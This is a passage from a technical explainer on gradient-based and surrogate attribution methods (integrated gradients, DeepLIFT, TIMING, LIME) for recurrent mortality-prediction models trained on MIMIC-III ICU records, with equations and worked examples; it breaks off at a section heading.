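# Gradient-based and surrogate explainers for recurrent models trained on ICU data

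## What is an explainer asked to do for an ICU prediction model?

An explainer is a method that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a trained model's prediction. In intensive care units (ICUs), the model is often a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of measurements in order, and the prediction is often the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Gradient-based explainers use the derivatives of the trained network itself, while surrogate explainers fit a second model to imitate the network and derive the explanation from that model. Experiments must determine which approach more accurately explains a network trained on ICU data, and much of the experimental work uses a single prediction task.

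### The ICU record as a grid

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) built the task from the records of 22,988 adult ICU admissions in MIMIC-III, a public hospital database, using 48 hours of data from each. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) later tested fourteen explainers on the same admissions, with 32 variables per patient. Each patient's data form a grid of 32 variables by 48 hours, or 1,536 cells, each for one variable at one hour, such as lactate at hour 12.

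Eight of the variables are bedside readings, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation. Twenty are laboratory tests, such as lactate, potassium and platelet count. The other four (age, gender, ethnicity, and whether this is the patient's first ICU admission) do not change during the stay, but each takes up 48 cells.

Published descriptions of the task differ in small ways that affect comparisons between papers. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 31 variables, because the original data preparation had accidentally dropped one laboratory test and Jang and colleagues put it back. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the target as death within the next 48 hours, whereas both later papers describe it as death in hospital.

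*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 ICU stays by 38,597 adults at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012; 11.5% of the adults' hospital admissions ended in death. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 ICU stays at the same hospital between 2008 and 2022. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) covers almost 34,000 admissions to the ICU in Bern, Switzerland, with most bedside readings taken every two minutes.

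The records behind the grid have many gaps. Nurses in the Boston units charted vital signs about once an hour, but laboratory results arrive only when someone orders a test. The average MIMIC-III admission produced 380 laboratory results, counting every kind of test over the whole hospital stay. Even if all 380 came from the 20 tests and 48 hours in the task, they would fill fewer than two fifths of the 960 laboratory cells, and the rest would still need values.

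Tonekaboni and colleagues averaged the readings within each hour. They filled in missing laboratory values with the most recent result and missing vital signs with an average. They excluded patients who had no reading for some variable, and rescaled every variable to mean zero and unit variance. Jang and colleagues followed the same procedure, except that they filled every missing entry with one constant.

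These choices affect what an explainer can find. A lactate value copied from hour 12 to hour 13 is indistinguishable from a new measurement, so an explainer can give a high score to a value that nobody measured at that hour. Filling gaps with a constant instead produces runs of identical values, which are a sign that nobody ordered the test. A network can learn from that too, since doctors tend to order tests for patients who worry them. Some ICU models receive this information explicitly. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) analyses a MIMIC-III mortality model with 76 inputs, some of which flag values interpolated during data preparation. The 32-variable grid has no such flags.

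### How a recurrent network processes the grid

A recurrent network takes the grid one hour at a time. It carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the hours so far, and at each hour it computes a new state from the old state and the current measurements. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the traditional form as

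$$h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ holds the values for hour $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that hour, and $h_0$ is zero. $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices learned in training, and $g$ is a bounded function such as tanh. For the mortality task, a final layer converts the hidden state into a probability of death.

This simple network has trouble with long records because it overwrites its whole state every hour. Training also relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and these usually shrink as they are calculated back through many hours. An early event that matters at hour 48 may then have almost no influence on what the network learns.

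The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is one remedy. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translating text. In the notation of Chung and colleagues, the update for each hour is

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$

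$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The vector $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate for the new state.

The update gate $z_t$ sets the blend of old state and candidate, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares it to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. A unit keeps its old content when $z_t = 0$ and replaces it with the candidate when $z_t = 1$. The reset gate $r_t$ acts earlier, when the candidate is computed. When $r_t$ is close to 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current hour's input, as it would at the start of the record.

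Small differences in the update gate add up over two days. Suppose a unit's gate stays at 0.01 throughout. Along the direct path from state to state, 62% of what the unit held after hour 1 is still there after hour 48. With the gate at 0.1, less than 1% is left. Both gates depend on the measurements, so the same lactate value can have a lasting effect in one patient and a brief one in another. (Cho and colleagues attach $z_t$ to the old state and $1 - z_t$ to the candidate. The model is the same, but a gate value near 1 then means "keep" where in the equations above it means "replace".)

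The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older of the two designs, keeps a separate memory $c_t$ alongside the hidden state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

In an LSTM, a forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory and an input gate $i_t$ scales the new content $\tilde{c}_t$. These gates can change independently, whereas a GRU must keep less old memory to take in more new content. An output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives, whereas a GRU exposes its whole state. Chung and colleagues compared the two designs on music and speech data and found neither clearly better.

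For the mortality task, the predictor (the trained model to be explained) is usually a GRU with a single layer of 200 hidden units. With 32 inputs, the six matrices in the GRU equations hold 139,200 weights, and no single weight has a clinical meaning. Tonekaboni and colleagues used a somewhat smaller GRU and measured an area under the ROC curve of about 0.79 on patients held back from training. This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 79% of the time. The model is useful but still makes many wrong predictions, and an explainer has to explain those too.

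### What an attribution is

In the definition of Jang and colleagues, the predictor $F$ takes a patient's record $x$, a grid of $T$ hours by $D$ variables, and the explainer returns a grid of numbers $A(F, x)$ of the same size. Each number, called an attribution, scores how much one cell of the record contributed to the predicted probability. A signed attribution is positive if the cell raised the probability and negative if it lowered it, while an unsigned attribution gives only the size of the contribution.

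The probability in this definition is that of the outcome predicted to be more likely, so the sign of an attribution must be read relative to that outcome. Most ICU patients survive. For a patient who is predicted to survive, a positive attribution on blood pressure means that the reading raised the predicted probability of survival.

The invented grid below shows four variables over four hours for a patient whose predicted probability of death is 0.70, so a plus sign means "towards death".

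| Variable | Hour 10 | Hour 11 | Hour 12 | Hour 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Systolic blood pressure | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Oxygen saturation | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Age | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Lactate at hour 12 contributed most. Oxygen saturation at the same hour lowered the predicted risk. An unsigned explainer would report that cell as 0.06 and rank it third of the sixteen, ahead of every blood pressure reading, and a doctor could not tell from the score that the reading was reassuring. If the laboratory measured lactate at hour 12 and the data preparation copied the value forward, the +0.09 at hour 13 is the contribution of the copied value.

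Gradient-based and surrogate explainers can both fill in such a grid, but they calculate the numbers differently. The gradient-based explainers compared here, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, pass derivatives or differences in activation back through the predictor, so they need access to its internals. They measure contributions relative to a reference input, a neutral record that is often all zeros. Among the surrogate explainers, LIME needs only the predictor's outputs. It alters the record many times, collects the predictions, and fits a simple model that holds for that one patient. TimeX and its successor TimeX++ train a larger substitute model on many records in advance. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) warn in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* that LIME's explanation may be unfaithful if the original model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient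 being explained. Gradient-based explainers avoid this problem because they don't use a substitute model, but their attributions can mislead for other reasons, such as a poorly chosen reference input.

### What the predictor used, what causes death, and what convinces a doctor

"Lactate mattered for this patient" can mean that the predictor's output depended on the lactate entries in its input, that lactate or whatever raised it was killing the patient, or that a doctor reading the chart would also have pointed to lactate. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

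A predictor learns whatever associations help it forecast deaths, whether or not they are causal. For example, high lactate often accompanies a failing circulation. A treatment that lowered lactate without changing the circulation might well lower the predicted risk, but it would not save any patients. Even an accurate attribution for lactate is therefore not evidence about what to treat.

Using recorded outcomes can also distort tests of an explainer. One common test deletes the cells with the highest attributions and measures how much less accurately the predictor then forecasts the actual deaths. Jang and colleagues object that this shifts the focus from the model to the data. If the predictor had learned a spurious correlation, deleting the cells behind it could improve the forecasts, and an explainer that had correctly identified those cells would score poorly.

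An explainer's agreement with doctors is also separate from its accuracy about the model, and researchers easily confuse the two. Jang and colleagues show that signed explainers highlight lactate in a patient whose death the model correctly predicted, while unsigned explainers do not clearly do so. They take this as a sign that unsigned explainers are worse both at explaining the model and at matching clinical knowledge. The result supports only the conclusion about clinical knowledge, because if the GRU made little use of lactate for that patient, an explainer that passed over lactate would have been right.

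It is also easy to find a clinical explanation for attributions after seeing them. For patients the model correctly predicted would survive, the same paper interprets the attributions as consistent with evidence that lower blood pressure promotes stability, and cites a trial of blood-pressure control. But low blood pressure in intensive care is often a sign of shock, so a doctor could have found the opposite pattern just as convincing.

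Plausibility is agreement with what a clinician would expect. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the predictor used, and the comparison between gradient-based and surrogate explainers concerns only faithfulness. Di Martino and Delmastro likewise treat clinical validation and objective measures of quality separately. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that an explanation may offer no immediate clinical insight, but they refuse to trust one if the inputs it highlights have no effect on the model's output. Putting faithfulness first seems right for anyone auditing a model before a hospital uses it, because a faithful explanation will look absurd if the predictor relies on something absurd, and the auditor needs to see that.

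Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Liu and colleagues state that the truly important cells in the MIMIC-III task are unknown. Researchers can build artificial data in which they know which inputs determined the outcome, but Jang and colleagues point out that a network trained on such data may still have relied on other inputs. The remaining option is to change the patient's record and observe how the prediction changes.

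## How do integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign credit inside a recurrent model?

The most direct way to score a cell is to take the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to the cell's value. For lactate at hour 12, this derivative measures how quickly the prediction would change if the recorded value changed slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute derivatives during training, computes the derivatives for all 1,536 cells in a single backward pass. Multiplying each derivative by the cell's value gives an attribution called gradient times input.

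A derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, whereas an attribution is supposed to measure how much the input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a formula for an investor's future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose $x_2$, which has the larger slope. But if the investor put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and $x_2$ for only \$10,000. Gradient times input recovers these contributions exactly because the formula, unlike a recurrent network, is linear.

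### Why the plain gradient fails

Gradient times input can understate the contribution of a saturated unit, one that has responded so fully that small changes in its input barely affect its output. Suppose a unit outputs $\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is 0 for a neutral record and 6 for the patient. The output rises from 0.500 to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, falls from 0.25 at $u = 0$ to 0.0025 at $u = 6$. Gradient times input uses the slope at the patient's value, so it assigns only $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$ to a change of 0.498.

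A GRU with 200 hidden units evaluates 28,800 sigmoids and tanhs over 48 hourly steps, and any of them can saturate. The gates that matter most for memory are often the saturated ones. A unit keeps an early lactate value for two days only if its update gate stays close to 0, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The plain gradient therefore gives hardly any credit to the measurements that kept the gate closed.

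### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the problem by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$ and moves the whole record in a straight line towards the patient's real record $x$. For the cell at hour $t$ and variable $d$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

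Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled. The integral is the average gradient for the cell along the path, and the factor in front is the cell's distance from its reference value. In the sigmoid example, the average slope between 0 and 6 is 0.083, and multiplying it by 6 gives 0.498, the full change in the sigmoid's output.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

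$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

Too few steps give a poor estimate. For the sigmoid, five steps produce 0.349 and fifty produce 0.483. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because that network was highly non-linear. Fan and colleagues used 50 in their clinical benchmark. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so computing time grows in proportion to $m$.

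Gates multiply one quantity by another. A simple example is $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference input. The derivative with respect to each input is the other input, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $x_2$. These sum to 12, twice the output of 6.

For integrated gradients, the inputs at fraction $\alpha$ of the path are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The attributions are

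$$x_1:\; 2 \int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3, \qquad x_2:\; 3 \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$$

The integrated gradients attributions add up to the output of 6. Gradient times input counts the product twice because it measures the effect of each factor while the other is already at its full value. Integrated gradients increases both factors together along the path, so they share the credit.

### The axioms

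Researchers have no known correct attributions for a neural network, so Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties they think any reasonable attribution should have.

**Completeness** requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction for the record and the prediction for the reference input:

$$\sum_{t,d} A_{t,d} = F(x) - F(x')$$

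*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains this as a full accounting of the change in the prediction, so a reader can treat each attribution as a share of that change. The sixteen attributions in the invented grid shown earlier add up to 0.28, and the patient's predicted probability of death was 0.70. If integrated gradients had produced that grid and the record had no other cells, the prediction for the reference input would have to be 0.42. With a real model, a user can check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more integration steps if the sum is off.

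**Sensitivity** has two parts. If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in cell $(t,d)$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_{t,d} \neq 0$. If $F$ does not depend on a cell, that cell's attribution must be zero. Completeness guarantees the first part, because a single differing cell has to receive the whole change. The plain gradient violates the first part, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but it is flat at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is 0.

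**Implementation invariance** requires an attribution method $A$ to give equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. If $F_1(x) = F_2(x)$ for every $x$, then $A(F_1, x) = A(F_2, x)$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that if a method violates this axiom, its attributions may carry information about the architecture. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on derivatives of the overall function.

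These axioms do not single out one method. For the product example, attributions of 6 and 0 would also be complete. Sundararajan and colleagues consider only methods that integrate gradients along a path from the reference input to the record, and prove that only the straight-line path always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts this and later uniqueness results as support for integrated gradients but notes that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

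The choice of path matters even in simple cases. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective". I would add that the axioms determine how the credits must add up, but not whether the chosen path passes through inputs on which the predictor's behaviour is meaningful.

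### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which pursues the same goal with less computation. DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference input and on the patient's record, stores every unit's activation in both runs, and then makes one backward pass. This pass uses each unit's average slope between its two stored activations instead of the slope at a single point that backpropagation uses.

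Write $\Delta x$ for the difference between a unit's activation on the record and on the reference input, and $C_{\Delta x \Delta y}$ for the part of $\Delta y$ that DeepLIFT credits to $\Delta x$. The multiplier is the credit per unit of difference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta y}}{\Delta x}$$

Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do. To get from an input $x$ to a later unit $z$, DeepLIFT multiplies along each route through an intermediate unit $y$ and adds up the routes:

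$$m_{\Delta x \Delta z} = \sum_{y} m_{\Delta y \Delta z} \, m_{\Delta x \Delta y}$$

For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a function of one input, such as a sigmoid or tanh, the rescale rule sets

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

In the saturated sigmoid example this is $0.498 / 6 = 0.083$, the same average slope as from integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT computes it without intermediate steps. The rules also give DeepLIFT a form of completeness, the summation-to-delta property: $\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = \Delta y$.

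Shrikumar and colleagues also propose a RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. When a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, this rule gives each input half the credit, whereas the rescale rule gives all of it to the smaller one.

The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the score that enters the final sigmoid instead of the probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when a patient has many abnormal readings, the same limited rise is split among more of them. Each reading may then get a smaller attribution than it would in a patient with only one abnormal reading, even if it adds more to the score. Integrated gradients has the same problem. Jang and colleagues explain the probability, so the sizes of their attributions are hard to compare between patients.

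DeepLIFT can break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always produce the same output:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both networks output 1. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the DeepLIFT multiplier is 0.5 and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer multiplier is 1 and the inner ReLU on $x_1$ has a multiplier of 2/3, so the DeepLIFT attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

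Two training runs could arrive at the same function with different weights and yield different DeepLIFT explanations for the same patient, because the average slopes DeepLIFT uses do not obey the chain rule in general. Multiplying them along a chain of one-input functions gives the correct result, since the intermediate differences cancel, but this no longer holds once a unit combines several inputs.

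### Products between gates

DeepLIFT's linear and rescale rules do not cover multiplication, including the gate products in a GRU, where both factors depend on the patient's record. *ISeeU* (2019), which applied DeepLIFT to ICU mortality prediction, describes DeepLIFT as a method for feed-forward networks. Shrikumar and colleagues expected it to be useful for recurrent networks because these have saturating units, but left open how to apply it to them.

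Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the rescale rule equals the input's difference from the reference times a modified gradient, in which average slopes replace the slopes of the non-linear units. This formulation has no special rule for multiplication, so it uses the ordinary derivative there. For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), it gives 6 and 6, as gradient times input does. Summation-to-delta fails because these attributions sum to 12, while the product is 6.

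The table adds a more realistic gate, $\sigma(a)\,c$, with gate signal $a = 5$, content $c = 2$ and both references at zero. Its output is 2.0 to one decimal place. The last row uses a rule that splits a product evenly, crediting each factor with its own change times the average of the other factor's values at the reference and at the input.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum (output 6) | $a$ | $c$ | Sum (output 2.0) |
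|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary derivative at the product | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT, even split of the product | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Gradient times input gives nearly the right total for the saturated gate, but only because it assigns almost no credit to the gate signal. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which are both complete, still give different values for the gate's contribution.

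Ancona and colleagues also tested the problem on trained networks. For each set size, they removed 100 random sets of input features and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. DeepLIFT closely matched integrated gradients on most networks, but not on an LSTM that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They advise against this formulation of DeepLIFT for networks with such multiplications.

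### What a standard library computes

Captum, an open-source library from Meta, provides both methods for PyTorch networks. Its developers say in the *DeepLift* documentation that they cannot access the sigmoids and tanhs inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, RNN and GRU layers. Captum's source code lists twelve types of layer that receive DeepLIFT rules, none of them recurrent, and leaves unlisted operations unchanged. The backward pass inside a built-in GRU therefore uses ordinary gradients.

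In the simplest mortality model, a built-in GRU followed by a weighted sum and a sigmoid, DeepLIFT's rescale rule applies only to the final sigmoid, and it multiplies every input cell's attribution by the same positive number. With a zero reference input, DeepLIFT therefore ranks the cells in the same order as gradient times input. A poor result for DeepLIFT on such a network may be evidence about gradient times input rather than about the rescale rule.

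The developers suggest writing a custom recurrent cell whose parts the library can access. Captum's *FAQ* warns users not to reuse a module in the forward pass, but such a cell normally reuses its sigmoid and tanh modules every hour. The library stores only a module's latest activations and deletes them after one backward step, so the next backward step through a reused module raises an error.

The current source code also applies DeepLIFT rules to sigmoids, tanhs and products written as direct function calls, although the FAQ still advises against such calls for non-linear functions. For products, it uses the even split in the table. A GRU written with these calls could therefore avoid the double counting, but a user would have to check which version of the library produced a published score.

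The DeepLIFT implementation in PyHealth, the library in which Fan and colleagues released their benchmark, has a similar limit. It handles functions applied to one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for other operations. As a simple check, Captum can report the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the prediction. In the product example, ordinary derivatives would leave a gap of 6.

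Integrated gradients use only ordinary gradients, so they do not need access to the inside of the recurrent layer. The main practical obstacle is that NVIDIA's cuDNN software, which speeds up recurrent layers on graphics processors, does not compute their gradients when the model is in evaluation mode. The FAQ's solution is to disable cuDNN.

### Choosing a reference input for a patient

Both methods explain the difference between a model's prediction for an input and its prediction for a reference input, so the explanation depends on the choice of reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and has a prediction near zero, such as a black image for an image model, but ICU data have no obvious equivalent.

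The meaning of zero depends on how researchers prepared the data. In raw units, a blood pressure or oxygen saturation of zero is impossible in a patient with a working circulation. After Tonekaboni and colleagues' rescaling, zero is the average of each variable. For a flag that records whether a nurse took a measurement, zero may mean the value is missing. For gender, coded as two numbers and then rescaled, zero lies between the two codes and so matches no patient.

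Using the average as the reference also means that a reading exactly at the average always gets an attribution of zero, because both formulas multiply by the cell's distance from its reference value. A normal blood pressure may be the main reason a feverish patient's predicted risk is low, but the explanation would not show it. When missing values are filled with a constant equal to the reference value, those cells also get no credit, even if the predictor has learned to associate a missing test with lower risk. If the constant differs from the reference value, it gets an attribution as though it were a real measurement.

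The prediction for an average record will often not be near zero. For most patients the explained outcome is survival, and the model probably gives an average record a high probability of survival too. The attributions for a typical survivor therefore divide up the small difference between that patient's prediction and the prediction for the average record.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" An average record is a sensible reference for explaining why a patient's predicted risk is above average. The patient's own first readings, repeated for 48 hours, might be a better choice for explaining why the risk has risen since admission. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues also averaged the results over several references.

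GradientSHAP, which Captum also provides, builds in this averaging. It draws reference inputs at random from a chosen set and pairs each with a slightly noisy copy of the record. For each pair, it takes the gradient at a random point between the two and multiplies it by their difference, then averages the results. The attributions add up to approximately the patient's prediction minus the average prediction for the references. That average corresponds to what Di Martino and Delmastro call the base value in SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

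### Scaled records and TIMING

With a zero reference, each point on the path of integrated gradients is the patient's record multiplied by $\alpha$. Halfway along, a record in raw units with a temperature of 38 °C and an oxygen saturation of 94% becomes one with 19 °C and 47%. The values are less implausible if the data are rescaled so that zero is the average, but near the start of the path every variable still stays almost exactly average for two days, which does not happen in real patients. The predictor was not trained on such out-of-distribution inputs, yet their gradients count as much as those near the real record.

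Scaling also changes the gates. In the GRU equations given earlier, which have no bias terms, an all-zero record sets every update gate to 0.5. Along the direct path from state to state, a unit then loses half its content each hour and keeps less than 0.1% after ten hours. Gradients near the reference input can therefore pass little credit to early measurements by this route, even if the gates preserve those measurements when the model runs on the patient's real record. This could push attributions towards the latest hours. Trained bias terms change these values, but near the reference input the gates still behave as they would for an almost empty record.

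Jang and colleagues add that scaling all cells together preserves the relationships between hours, so integrated gradients cannot register what happens when those relationships break. Their alternative, TIMING, leaves random segments of the record at their true values while the rest moves along the path. Let $M$ be a mask with 1 for each cell that moves and 0 for each cell that keeps its value. For one mask, the attribution is

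$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d}\, M_{t,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

TIMING averages this over random masks, counting only those in which the cell itself moves:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) \,\big|\, M_{t,d} = 1\big]$$

Each mask keeps $n$ segments, and each segment is a run of consecutive hours in one variable. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, which may overlap. Running the full method for many masks would be slow, so the algorithm draws a new mask at every point on a single path:

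1. Multiply the record by the current $\alpha$.
2. Pick 50 random segments and restore their true values.
3. Compute the gradient, and set it to zero in the restored cells.
4. Add the result to a running total, and move to the next $\alpha$.
5. At the end, divide each cell's total by the number of steps in which it was not restored, and multiply by its value.

Jang and colleagues report a running time of about 0.04 seconds per patient and slightly higher scores than integrated gradients on the mortality task.

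TIMING satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance but not completeness. In the product example, $x_1$ gets 3, as before, when both inputs move, and $2 \times 3 = 6$ when $x_2$ stays at 3. If the two cases are equally likely, its average attribution is 4.5. The same holds for $x_2$, so the attributions add up to 9 for an output of 6. They can still rank the cells, but a user can no longer read them as shares of the predicted risk or use their sum to check the calculation.

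The sampling rule also covers the middle of the stay more often than the ends, because each segment has to fit inside the 48 hours. With the default settings, each step restores about 73% of the cells in the middle hours but only about 16% of those in the first and last hours. The division in step 5 corrects for how often each cell moves, but the averages for the middle hours still use fewer gradients.

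Jang and colleagues argue that TIMING reduces the out-of-distribution problem because restoring segments brings each intermediate record closer to the real one. But a closer record can still be unrealistic. A restored run of lactate values can begin abruptly after hours near zero, or indicate severe shock while blood pressure remains almost average. Such patterns may also be absent from the predictor's training data.

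## How do LIME and TimeX explain a model through a substitute?

Surrogate explainers take their attributions from a second model. LIME fits a new linear model for every patient, whereas TimeX trains one neural network on a whole dataset and can then explain the prediction for any patient in a single forward pass.

LIME and TimeX therefore use different evidence to score a measurement such as a patient's lactate at hour 12. LIME uses how the predictor's output changed when that patient's own record was altered. TimeX uses a network trained on thousands of other patients, which may never have processed an altered version of that patient's record.

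### A linear model for one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that even a complicated model may be roughly linear close to one input. For an ICU record $x$, the procedure is:

1. Divide the record into $d$ parts, each a single cell or a group of cells.
2. Draw a random list $z'$ of $d$ zeros and ones, one for each part.
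3. Build an altered record $z$ that keeps the parts marked 1 and puts a substitute value in the parts marked 0.
4. Run the predictor on $z$ and store its output $F(z)$.
5. Give the altered record a weight $\pi(z)$ that is larger the more it resembles the patient's real record.
6. After $N$ repetitions, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $F(z)$ from $z'$.

The regression finds the intercept $\phi_0$ and coefficients $\phi_j$ that minimise

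$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi(z_k)\Big(F(z_k) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j z'_{k,j}\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

The coefficient $\phi_j$ is the attribution for part $j$. It can be positive or negative and has the units of the output, so a coefficient of 0.1 means keeping the part raises the predicted probability by about 0.1 in the linear model. The penalty $\Omega$, also called regularisation, keeps the explanation simple. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them all, while Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso to choose a fixed number $K$ of parts, then refit the coefficients of those parts by least squares.

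The weight comes from the proximity kernel

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance between the real and the altered record and $\kappa$ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel counts only slightly altered records, and a wide one counts all of them almost equally.

In an invented example, a patient's record has two parts, lactate and blood pressure, and the model predicts a 0.70 risk of death. The prediction is 0.60 if the altered record keeps only lactate, 0.45 if it keeps only blood pressure, and 0.40 if it keeps neither. Lactate therefore adds 0.25 when blood pressure is present and 0.20 when it is absent. A linear model has only one lactate coefficient, so it takes a weighted average of these two effects, with weights set by the kernel. In the table, the squared distance is the number of parts removed, and the regression has no penalty.

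| Kernel | Lactate | Blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four records weighted equally | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.300 |
| Width $\kappa = 1$ | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.323 |
| Very narrow | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.350 |

Removing both parts lowers the prediction by 0.30, so only the first row satisfies completeness. The narrow kernel measures the effect of each part while the other keeps its real value, so it counts their interaction twice, as gradient times input does with a product. Fan and colleagues explain that the coefficients equal Shapley values with one particular kernel and no penalty. This variant, Kernel SHAP, gives the first row in the example.

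LIME uses only the predictor's outputs, so it avoids the problems that gates and products cause for DeepLIFT. But it can only describe behaviour that depends on whether parts of the input are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can explain. Similarly, a mortality model might respond to how erratic a patient's blood pressure is, and a score for each reading would not show that.

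### Time segments in place of single cells

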